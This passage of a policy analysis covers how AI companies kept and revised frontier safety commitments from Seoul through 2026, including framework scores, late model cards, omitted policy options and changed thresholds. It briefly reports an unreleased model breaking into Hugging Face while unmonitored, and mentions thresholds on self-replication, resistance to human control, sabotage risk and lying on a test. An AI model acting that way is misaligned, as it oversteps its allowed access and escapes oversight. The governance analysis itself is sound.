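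*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework. Comparing them with the signatories is suggestive at best, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to write a framework would have been more willing.

### What the frameworks contain

A count of frameworks doesn't show how they differ. METR recorded in December 2025 which of 12 companies' frameworks contain the thresholds and halting conditions that companies promised at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, all from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table combines both sets of results.

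| Company | Framework before Seoul | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
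| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | No | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories have all three elements that form the core of the Seoul promise, and three of the six had frameworks before the summit. So at most three companies (G42, Meta and Microsoft) first published all three elements after making the promise. Cohere published its framework on time, but it has none of the three elements. Cohere left out autonomous AI and nuclear and radiological weapons because, it argued, studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That view is defensible, but Cohere had promised thresholds for severe risks and its framework doesn't set any.

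The three companies that started before Seoul average 29% on SaferAI's scale, and the other nine average 16%. The early start does not explain all the differences in scores, since Google DeepMind, one of the three, scored below both G42 and Meta. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

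All these scores are low partly because the benchmark is meant to be demanding, and Stelling and colleagues describe it as aspirational. They checked only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company would therefore score badly if its excellent procedures were unpublished, and it could score well even if its threshold was far too high to catch a dangerous model. Immature science can't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

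The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, had reached a similar verdict when the deadline passed, judging that ten of the original 16 signatories had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise. Its highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. The F grades probably went to the original signatories without a full framework, since there were also six of them.

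xAI had the most trouble finishing. It released a draft in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, according to Çelebi (2025). The final text came out in August, without some capability thresholds that had been in the draft. As its standard for releasing a model, xAI chose a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model could therefore lie in 49% of the test's cases and pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger it is supposed to cover.

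Later improvements are even harder to credit to the Seoul commitments. xAI (2025) stated in a new version of its framework, dated 30 December 2025, that the framework complied with California's law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

### Precedents for the EU code

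Before the EU code was final, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared its third draft with the published documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. That is considerable precedent, but a relevant passage does not necessarily show compliance, and the researchers did not claim that it did. A measure with precedents at five companies could also be entirely new to the others.

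All 12 frameworks in METR's later survey include safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, and 11 cover the security of weights. Nine state when or how often the company will test its models. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't do this. These figures may overstate how common the practices were before the code, because METR compiled them five months after the code's final text came out, and some companies had revised their frameworks by then.

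The drafters of the safety chapter also drew on the management practices of older industries, which had the least precedent among AI companies. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies scored above 10% on processes for discovering kinds of risk not listed in advance, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

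Reporting duties were also new to many providers. Signatories to the safety chapter must describe how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the requests it should refuse. Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute examined in 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed specification of this kind. Meta had promised one but not yet released it.

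The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity. In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body, although it had signed the code the previous year. Anthropic had written incident-reporting procedures to comply with the AI Act and California's law.

### Missing and late safety reports

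Companies have several times released a model before publishing safety information that critics thought they had promised. The best-documented case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April that the company considered the release "experimental". About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. It published a longer report in late June.

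Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration and again when it agreed to follow the Hiroshima Code. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments as well (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They complained that the first card lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government institutes had taken part.

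Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. But by its own account, the institute received the model only after the March release.

Google had claimed that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the commitments did not cover it. Its better defence is that neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a safety report or specifies whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The lawmakers seem to have recognised these gaps, because they asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. Google still went against the purpose of the promise by releasing a leading model to anyone who wanted it and explaining its risks weeks later.

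The British government, which had sponsored the commitments, did not say whether Google had broken them. When a member of Parliament asked for its assessment in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's recent framework. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

OpenAI's case is a weaker example of a breach. Nolan reports that the company decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so the company probably complied with their wording. Meta did publish a model card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it as about as short and limited as Google's.

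xAI has the longest record of missing reports. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed itself in its own draft framework to share evaluation results, and did not respond when Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed or would appear. It published its first model card with the final framework that August. A year later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no model card or safety benchmarks of any kind, according to the trade publication Forkast.

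In the most recent complaint, again about OpenAI, the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that the company had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This time the watchdog could cite California's AI safety law as well as OpenAI's own commitment.

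### Leaders and followers

In the voluntary texts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly made public promises to do what they already did. All three had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, which it released before the White House announced its pledges. The texts could still have helped the public by making these practices harder to abandon, but the Future of Life Institute reports that all three companies, and Meta, have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The EU code required more of the leading companies, particularly on incident reporting and internal oversight, and it is backed by law.

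The effect on other companies depended heavily on whether they did anything after signing. In its 2026 index, the institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of indicators is not neutral, but the grades allow a comparison between signatories and non-signatories. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Signing alone made no visible difference to the grades. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but published no framework. Z.ai got a D-, the same as Alibaba, and Mistral got an F, the same as DeepSeek, though neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed.

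Publishing a framework probably did change something at companies such as Meta, Microsoft and G42. Before Seoul, Meta had no published framework describing when it would stop developing a model. It now has one that critics can hold it to. Meta was also the only company whose overall grade rose between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, from a D to a D+, though by then new laws were also encouraging such changes.

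It is much less certain that the new frameworks changed how these companies test and release models. Meta told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) found that the gap between companies was widening, as a few motivated ones adopted stronger controls and others neglected basic safeguards. If the voluntary texts had been bringing the lagging companies up to the leaders' level, the gap should have been narrowing by then.

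## Policy options the texts left out

A company could keep every promise in the four texts without asking a government for permission to train a model or accepting any new liability for harm. Politicians, researchers, campaigners and even some developers had publicly proposed such measures while the texts were being negotiated. The omission of these measures is useful evidence on agenda-setting, the channel of influence mentioned most often by the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Those experts worried about weak rules, and also about regulation that over-emphasises some policy goals at the expense of others.

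| Option | Who proposed it | Place in the four texts | Known opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | Sam Altman of OpenAI, May 2023; Anderljung and colleagues and Microsoft's president, July 2023; two US senators, September 2023 | None | IBM, which wanted rules for particular uses |
| A pause or ceiling on development | An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Only the conditional promise to stop in the Seoul commitments | Altman, who criticised the letter |
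| Thresholds set by governments | 27 countries and the EU, May 2024 | None for acceptable risk | None on public record |
| Compulsory independent audits | Negotiators of the AI Act, October 2023 | Outside testing of models in the EU code, with exceptions | Google, Microsoft |
| Legal liability | European Commission, September 2022; the two senators, September 2023 | None | 150 European companies, in a letter on the AI Act |
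| Binding protection of fundamental rights | European Parliament, June 2023 | A risk to consider in the EU code | Google and Microsoft, on discrimination |
| Protection of workers | European trade unions, 2022; Kenyan content moderators, 2023 | None | Uber, on AI used in employment |
| Reporting of environmental impact | European Parliament, June 2023 | Energy used in training, in the EU code | Google, Meta, Microsoft |

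Only the EU published full drafts. For the other three texts, outsiders can see that an option is missing but can't tell whether an official drafted it and later removed it.

### Options that never reached a published draft

Licensing AI models had unusually broad support for a few months in 2023. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery said Congress should regulate specific uses of AI, not the technology itself. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, outlined a law under which an independent body would issue licences and injured people could sue. Congress did not pass their plan. The EU did not choose licences either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not require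 regulators to approve an AI system before it goes on the market, and mostly relies on providers to assess their own compliance.

A pause had much less support among developers. The March 2023 letter asked them to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own developer, xAI, that July. Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. When ARC Evals presented the responsible scaling policy in September, it hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Its compromise was a pause that would begin only if a model failed certain tests, which is roughly what companies promised at Seoul.

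Governments did set one threshold in the AI Act, which treats a model as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. But this threshold only determines which providers have extra duties. The EU code lets signatories decide how much risk is acceptable by writing their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The shared thresholds that 27 countries and the EU promised in May 2024 would have moved part of that decision to governments. Governments seem to have let the plan lapse, and there is no public sign that companies opposed it.

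The European Commission and California legislators proposed liability rules for AI, but none of the four texts included any. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but abandoned it in February 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives citizens no private right of action, so they have to sue under other laws. In California, a 2024 bill would have let the attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm and required annual outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

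Workers received the least attention. European trade unions asked in 2022 for a directive on algorithms at work. In July 2023, Kenyans who had filtered violent and sexual material for ChatGPT petitioned their parliament to investigate the industry and protect such workers. None of the four texts mentions the people who label data or moderate content for AI developers. The AI Act classifies AI used in employment as high-risk, although Uber objected that including all such systems was "problematic". But the Act generally does not require private employers to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights, though it requires this of public bodies and some financial firms.

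### Options that were drafted and deleted

Most of the known deletions happened during the negotiations on the AI Act, which set the limits for the later code. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a draft that covered foundation models, roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models. It would have required developers to show the authorities what foreseeable risks their models posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The draft also referred to independent experts.

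Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes what companies wanted instead, based partly on lobbying papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove the references to independent experts and to replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency". Google and Meta also objected to environmental reporting. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the same four-column format as the negotiators' working document, with its suggestions in the column meant for the agreed wording.

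In October 2023, negotiators considered a tier of rules for the most capable models, including regular checks by independent auditors. Google asked them to reject the whole tier, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Microsoft had sent governments a position paper on these models four days before the press reported the tier, so it evidently had inside information.

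Some governments were also opposed. In August, the US government had suggested that the experts checking foundation models "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". France, Germany and Italy later resisted any binding rules for such models. Legislators settled on compulsory testing of the most advanced models, by the provider's own staff or outsiders, and reduced the environmental duty to documenting energy use.

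In 2023, Microsoft asked for the mention of independent experts to be deleted, and the deletion helped create a choice between internal and external testing. Microsoft later relied on that choice to argue against compulsory external assessment in the EU code. The argument failed, but it shows how a company can use a gap in one text to make a legal argument about the next.

Companies also had much more access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. These counts don't measure influence. The group published its report before the negotiations ended, and its heading, "An act with no teeth left", was premature, since the final law has binding rules for general-purpose models, backed by fines.

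Birhane and colleagues write that drafters diluted the EU code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. This fairly describes the third draft, in which the chairs downgraded discrimination, but not the final code, in which they partly reversed that change.

At least one prohibition disappeared much earlier. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that the Commission asked for ethics guidelines in 2018. He proposed "red lines", including one against AI "that people can no longer understand and control". In a newspaper article in April 2019, he wrote that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase from the guidelines. This is only one participant's account.

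### How an existing document narrows the choice

Drafters who start from a company's safety framework inherit its headings, which are usually dangerous capabilities, tests, thresholds, safeguards and internal responsibilities. People who comment on the draft respond to those headings, and can ask for a lower threshold or an outside tester by suggesting new wording for a clause. But if they think that a private company should not set the threshold at all, or should not build the model, they have no clause to amend and must persuade the drafters to start again. The debate narrows to how a developer should manage risk, and the other questions drop out without anyone having to argue against them.

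The British government's request to companies before the Bletchley summit covered nine subjects, most of them taken from the White House pledges. All nine were things for a developer to do, and none concerned what a government should permit.

American officials promoted the voluntary form of the pledges abroad, as well as their content. In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden told them to encourage allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made" (quoted in Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*). An ally that agreed could still discuss what companies should promise, but it had already accepted promises as the right instrument, at least for the time being.

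Governments can add provisions to a text that started with companies, as the G7 did with copyright and personal data. They can also accept less than a company offers, as when the Seoul text left out the independent audits that OpenAI had promised.

The Senate hearings at which Altman spoke are similarly mixed evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six of them from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In Leach's analysis, participants used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular forms of governance, while presenting the alternatives as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". But after only two of the hearings, the senators who led them proposed licences and a right to sue. An industry witness had put licensing on the agenda.

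### Three EU texts compared

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) trace how the European debate narrowed. They compare the 2019 ethics guidelines by Metzinger's expert group with the AI Act of 2024 and the code of practice of 2025 to identify the "sociotechnical imaginaries" in these texts, meaning shared visions of a desirable future and of the risks to avoid. They use "technosolutionism" to mean treating social problems as technical ones.

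The two researchers read each text closely and sorted relevant passages under eight headings:

- the future that AI should bring about
- global competition and leadership
- the values that justify intervention
- the actors responsible for governing AI
- whether AI is a problem or a solution
- the policy areas concerned
- the types of risk
- what AI is supposed to do

They fixed these headings in advance from theory, but also looked for patterns they had not expected.

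The clearest change is in who is responsible. The 2019 guidelines gave roles to developers, executives, regulators and citizens. The AI Act puts most duties on the companies that provide or use AI, and calls for individuals to become "AI literate". Under the code, signatories design, monitor and report on their own safeguards, while the AI Office supervises.

The basis for trust changed too. The 2019 group warned that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that under the code, a model becomes trustworthy to the extent that its provider can describe, measure and audit it. They also find that the guidelines covered social and environmental well-being, while the later texts leave out the physical resources and human labour behind AI, such as the Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour to help train ChatGPT. They describe these changes as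 "a gradual evolution rather than a rupture", towards documents that suit industry better.

Their point about labour is well supported, at least for the people who produce training data. Their point about the environment is overstated, because both the AI Act and the code require providers to document energy use, though this is only a small part of a model's environmental impact.

The comparison is also difficult because the 2019 text is a set of ethical guidelines for everyone, whereas the code explains to providers how to comply with a law. The code would therefore concentrate on providers whoever wrote it. Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the three texts are not equivalent, but they do not report checking whether different readers would have sorted the passages the same way. Because they studied finished texts, they can show that subjects became less prominent but not who caused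 the change. If Metzinger's account is right, industry had already influenced the earliest of the three.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Several options may be missing because they don't belong in a voluntary text. A company cannot license itself or create a right to sue that binds its competitors. The chairs of the EU code could only spell out duties already in the Act. The decision that mattered for licences and liability was therefore the earlier one to use voluntary texts or to leave these measures out of the law.

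Governments had their own reasons for that decision. The White House could not go further without new legislation, as its chief of staff conceded at the time. France and Germany hoped to build up domestic developers. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended "crucially" on developing AI there. But governments' reasons are hard to separate from companies' reasons. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, publicly called the planned rules for foundation models "counterproductive".

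It is also hard to argue that developers kept licences out when some had asked for them. But their support may not have extended to actual rules. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had also urged the EU to regulate uses of AI and not the technology. These actions are equally consistent with sincere support for an agency that would license only a few future models and with support for a rule that was far off combined with resistance to one that was imminent.

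The Seoul promise to stop partly addressed whether to build a model at all. The companies accepted that some models should not exist but kept the power to decide which ones.

Some options were probably left out without anyone opposing them. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the EU code gives little concrete guidance on controlling AI agents, which act for long periods with limited supervision, and does not discuss emergency stops for them. Such agents were only starting to spread when the chairs were writing, so the code may have been drafted too early to address them.

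The best test of the agenda-setting argument is an option that companies could have promised without a new law, such as fair pay for data workers, disclosure of energy use or independent audits. The Seoul commitments include none of these. The three company frameworks that preceded Seoul deal with dangerous capabilities rather than pay or energy use, so the companies' choice of starting point plausibly narrowed the result. That choice doesn't explain the absence of audits, because OpenAI had included them and someone left them out. Governments' own reluctance seems enough to explain the absence of licences and pauses, although industry lobbying may well have increased that reluctance.

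### Options that have returned

In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement led by Finland and Norway, revived several of the missing ideas. Its 22 original signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks, and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

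Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as supporters the next day. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries by 25 September, which did not include the United States or China. By early November there were about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The original list also lacked the UK and South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, and Japan, which had led the Hiroshima Process.

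The statement is less binding than the word "mandatory" suggests. The signatories called for testing as part of the "safety protocols" that companies should develop, but did not promise to legislate. Under the statement, states would meet if a model crossed a threshold, but the signatories did not specify who would set the threshold or whether development would stop in the meantime.

Other options have reappeared in separate agreements and laws. The accord that six developers signed with President Trump in the same month includes independent audits. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in Paris on 9 November, Finland and other governments, together with researchers and AI companies, promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents. The EU has also partly replaced its abandoned liability proposal with a revised Product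 Liability Directive that covers software. Legislators adopted it in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The Finnish-Norwegian statement does not mention licences, data workers or the environment. Its signatories included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya and Moldova, whose governments had no formal part in writing the four earlier texts. The signatories still asked mostly for testing, evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds, which had been the main subjects of company safety frameworks since 2023.

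## What happens when companies revise their own safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds like those in the Finnish-Norwegian statement, and companies often change them. Each Seoul signatory sets its thresholds in its own framework, so it can change what it has promised the British and South Korean governments by editing that framework, even though the text those governments published stays the same.

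Under Anthropic's old policy, for example, a model reached the threshold for automated AI research if it could do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this threshold with a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. A model with abilities between the two thresholds would no longer require the written explanation, even though the Seoul commitments had not changed.

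Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold. It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. This difficulty probably did not cause the change, which had been in preparation for much longer, but outsiders could not easily have known that from the dates.

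The table shows the main changes OpenAI and Anthropic have made to their safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, with the reasons given in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in the introduction and changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Company | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Retest after three months of improvements to a trained model | Retest after six months | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests |
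| March 2025 | Anthropic | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards move up a level | Abilities do not come in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Track persuasion as one of four main risks | Handle it outside the framework | New criteria for which risks to track |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No announced exception for rivals' releases | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | The risks from other companies' models may change |
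| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 security excludes only insiders compromised by highly sophisticated states | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | A company that paused alone could fall behind less careful ones |
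| July 2026 | Anthropic | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share widely |

### Changes based on experience

Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024, after reviewing how well it had followed its policy. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the interval between tests. It also stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought that abilities at that level justified them.

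This is plausibly a case of learning, since the company disclosed its lapses and explained what had gone wrong. But both changes made the policy easier to comply with, and the company relaxed a deadline it had missed itself.

The March 2025 revision was harder to notice. On its updates page, Anthropic described its new commitment to reconsider thresholds but did not mention the promise it replaced. Two months later, when the company released Claude Opus 4, the article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. After hearing from Anthropic, its author added that a marked-up comparison linked from the updates page did discuss the change.

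Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put level 3 safeguards into effect. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but the timing helps explain why Siméon Campos of SaferAI doubted it.

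OpenAI's April 2025 revision changed which dangers the company tracks. To qualify, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication went into a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Requiring risks to be measurable is sensible for setting thresholds, but it can exclude a serious danger because nobody has yet built a good test for it.

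### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI attached four conditions to its exception for rivals' releases. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception was one of the main targets of criticism, and that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among those who responded.

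The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a competitor releases a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon and has poor filters. Anyone who wants that help can get it from that model, so a second model with slightly better filters adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI could then satisfy the condition with safeguards it would have considered inadequate before the competitor's release. If several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the others.

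Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the second version of its framework, in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless developers adopt them widely, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In the third version, in September 2025, it tightened the framework in other ways, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanding its coverage of models that might resist human control. Google had by then signed the EU code, which requires companies to assess both dangers, so the law may have contributed to these changes.

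Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, built comparison with other models into its thresholds, so it didn't need a separate exception for competitors. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model would not meet that threshold if another model already on the market gave the same dangerous help. Meta's promise could therefore weaken when another company released a model, even if Meta did not revise its framework.

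### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy's third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now only recommends that the industry adopt stronger security against theft by the most capable states, and says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation unilaterally.

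Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. Its tests were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND report described the highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

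Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

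Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. The promise therefore does not cover a close race in which even one competitor is careless, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it remains free to pause in other cases.

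In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. These reports cover some models it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if that argument plays a major role. In the February version, outside review was required only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed information that mattered to the assessment.

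Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not follow. They also saw merit in Anthropic's point that the burdensome consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a threshold had given it an incentive not to do so. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They argued that if the problem was collective action, the company should push harder for regulation.

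Other critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers held this view, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, answered such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

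Karnofsky's account fits the October 2024 version of the policy better than the 2023 version. Williams and Freund point out that in 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic extended it to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who relied on the 2023 text had good reason to expect Anthropic to pause even in an ordinary commercial race.

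Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it made the policy stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for automated research if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, so moving it affects when Anthropic has to delay a model or submit to outside review. The July version was still the newest on Anthropic's website on 2 December 2026.

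### OpenAI's Astra and the November statement

Companies can also follow their frameworks when doing so slows their work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and that it paused some of the work. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical level during development as well as before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first to do so.

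Between those announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI then required continuous monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. It also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release.

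This is better evidence of learning than a change in wording, because OpenAI identified a specific failure and adopted an expensive remedy. The new monitoring does not show whether the rewritten thresholds will be stricter. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, though the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

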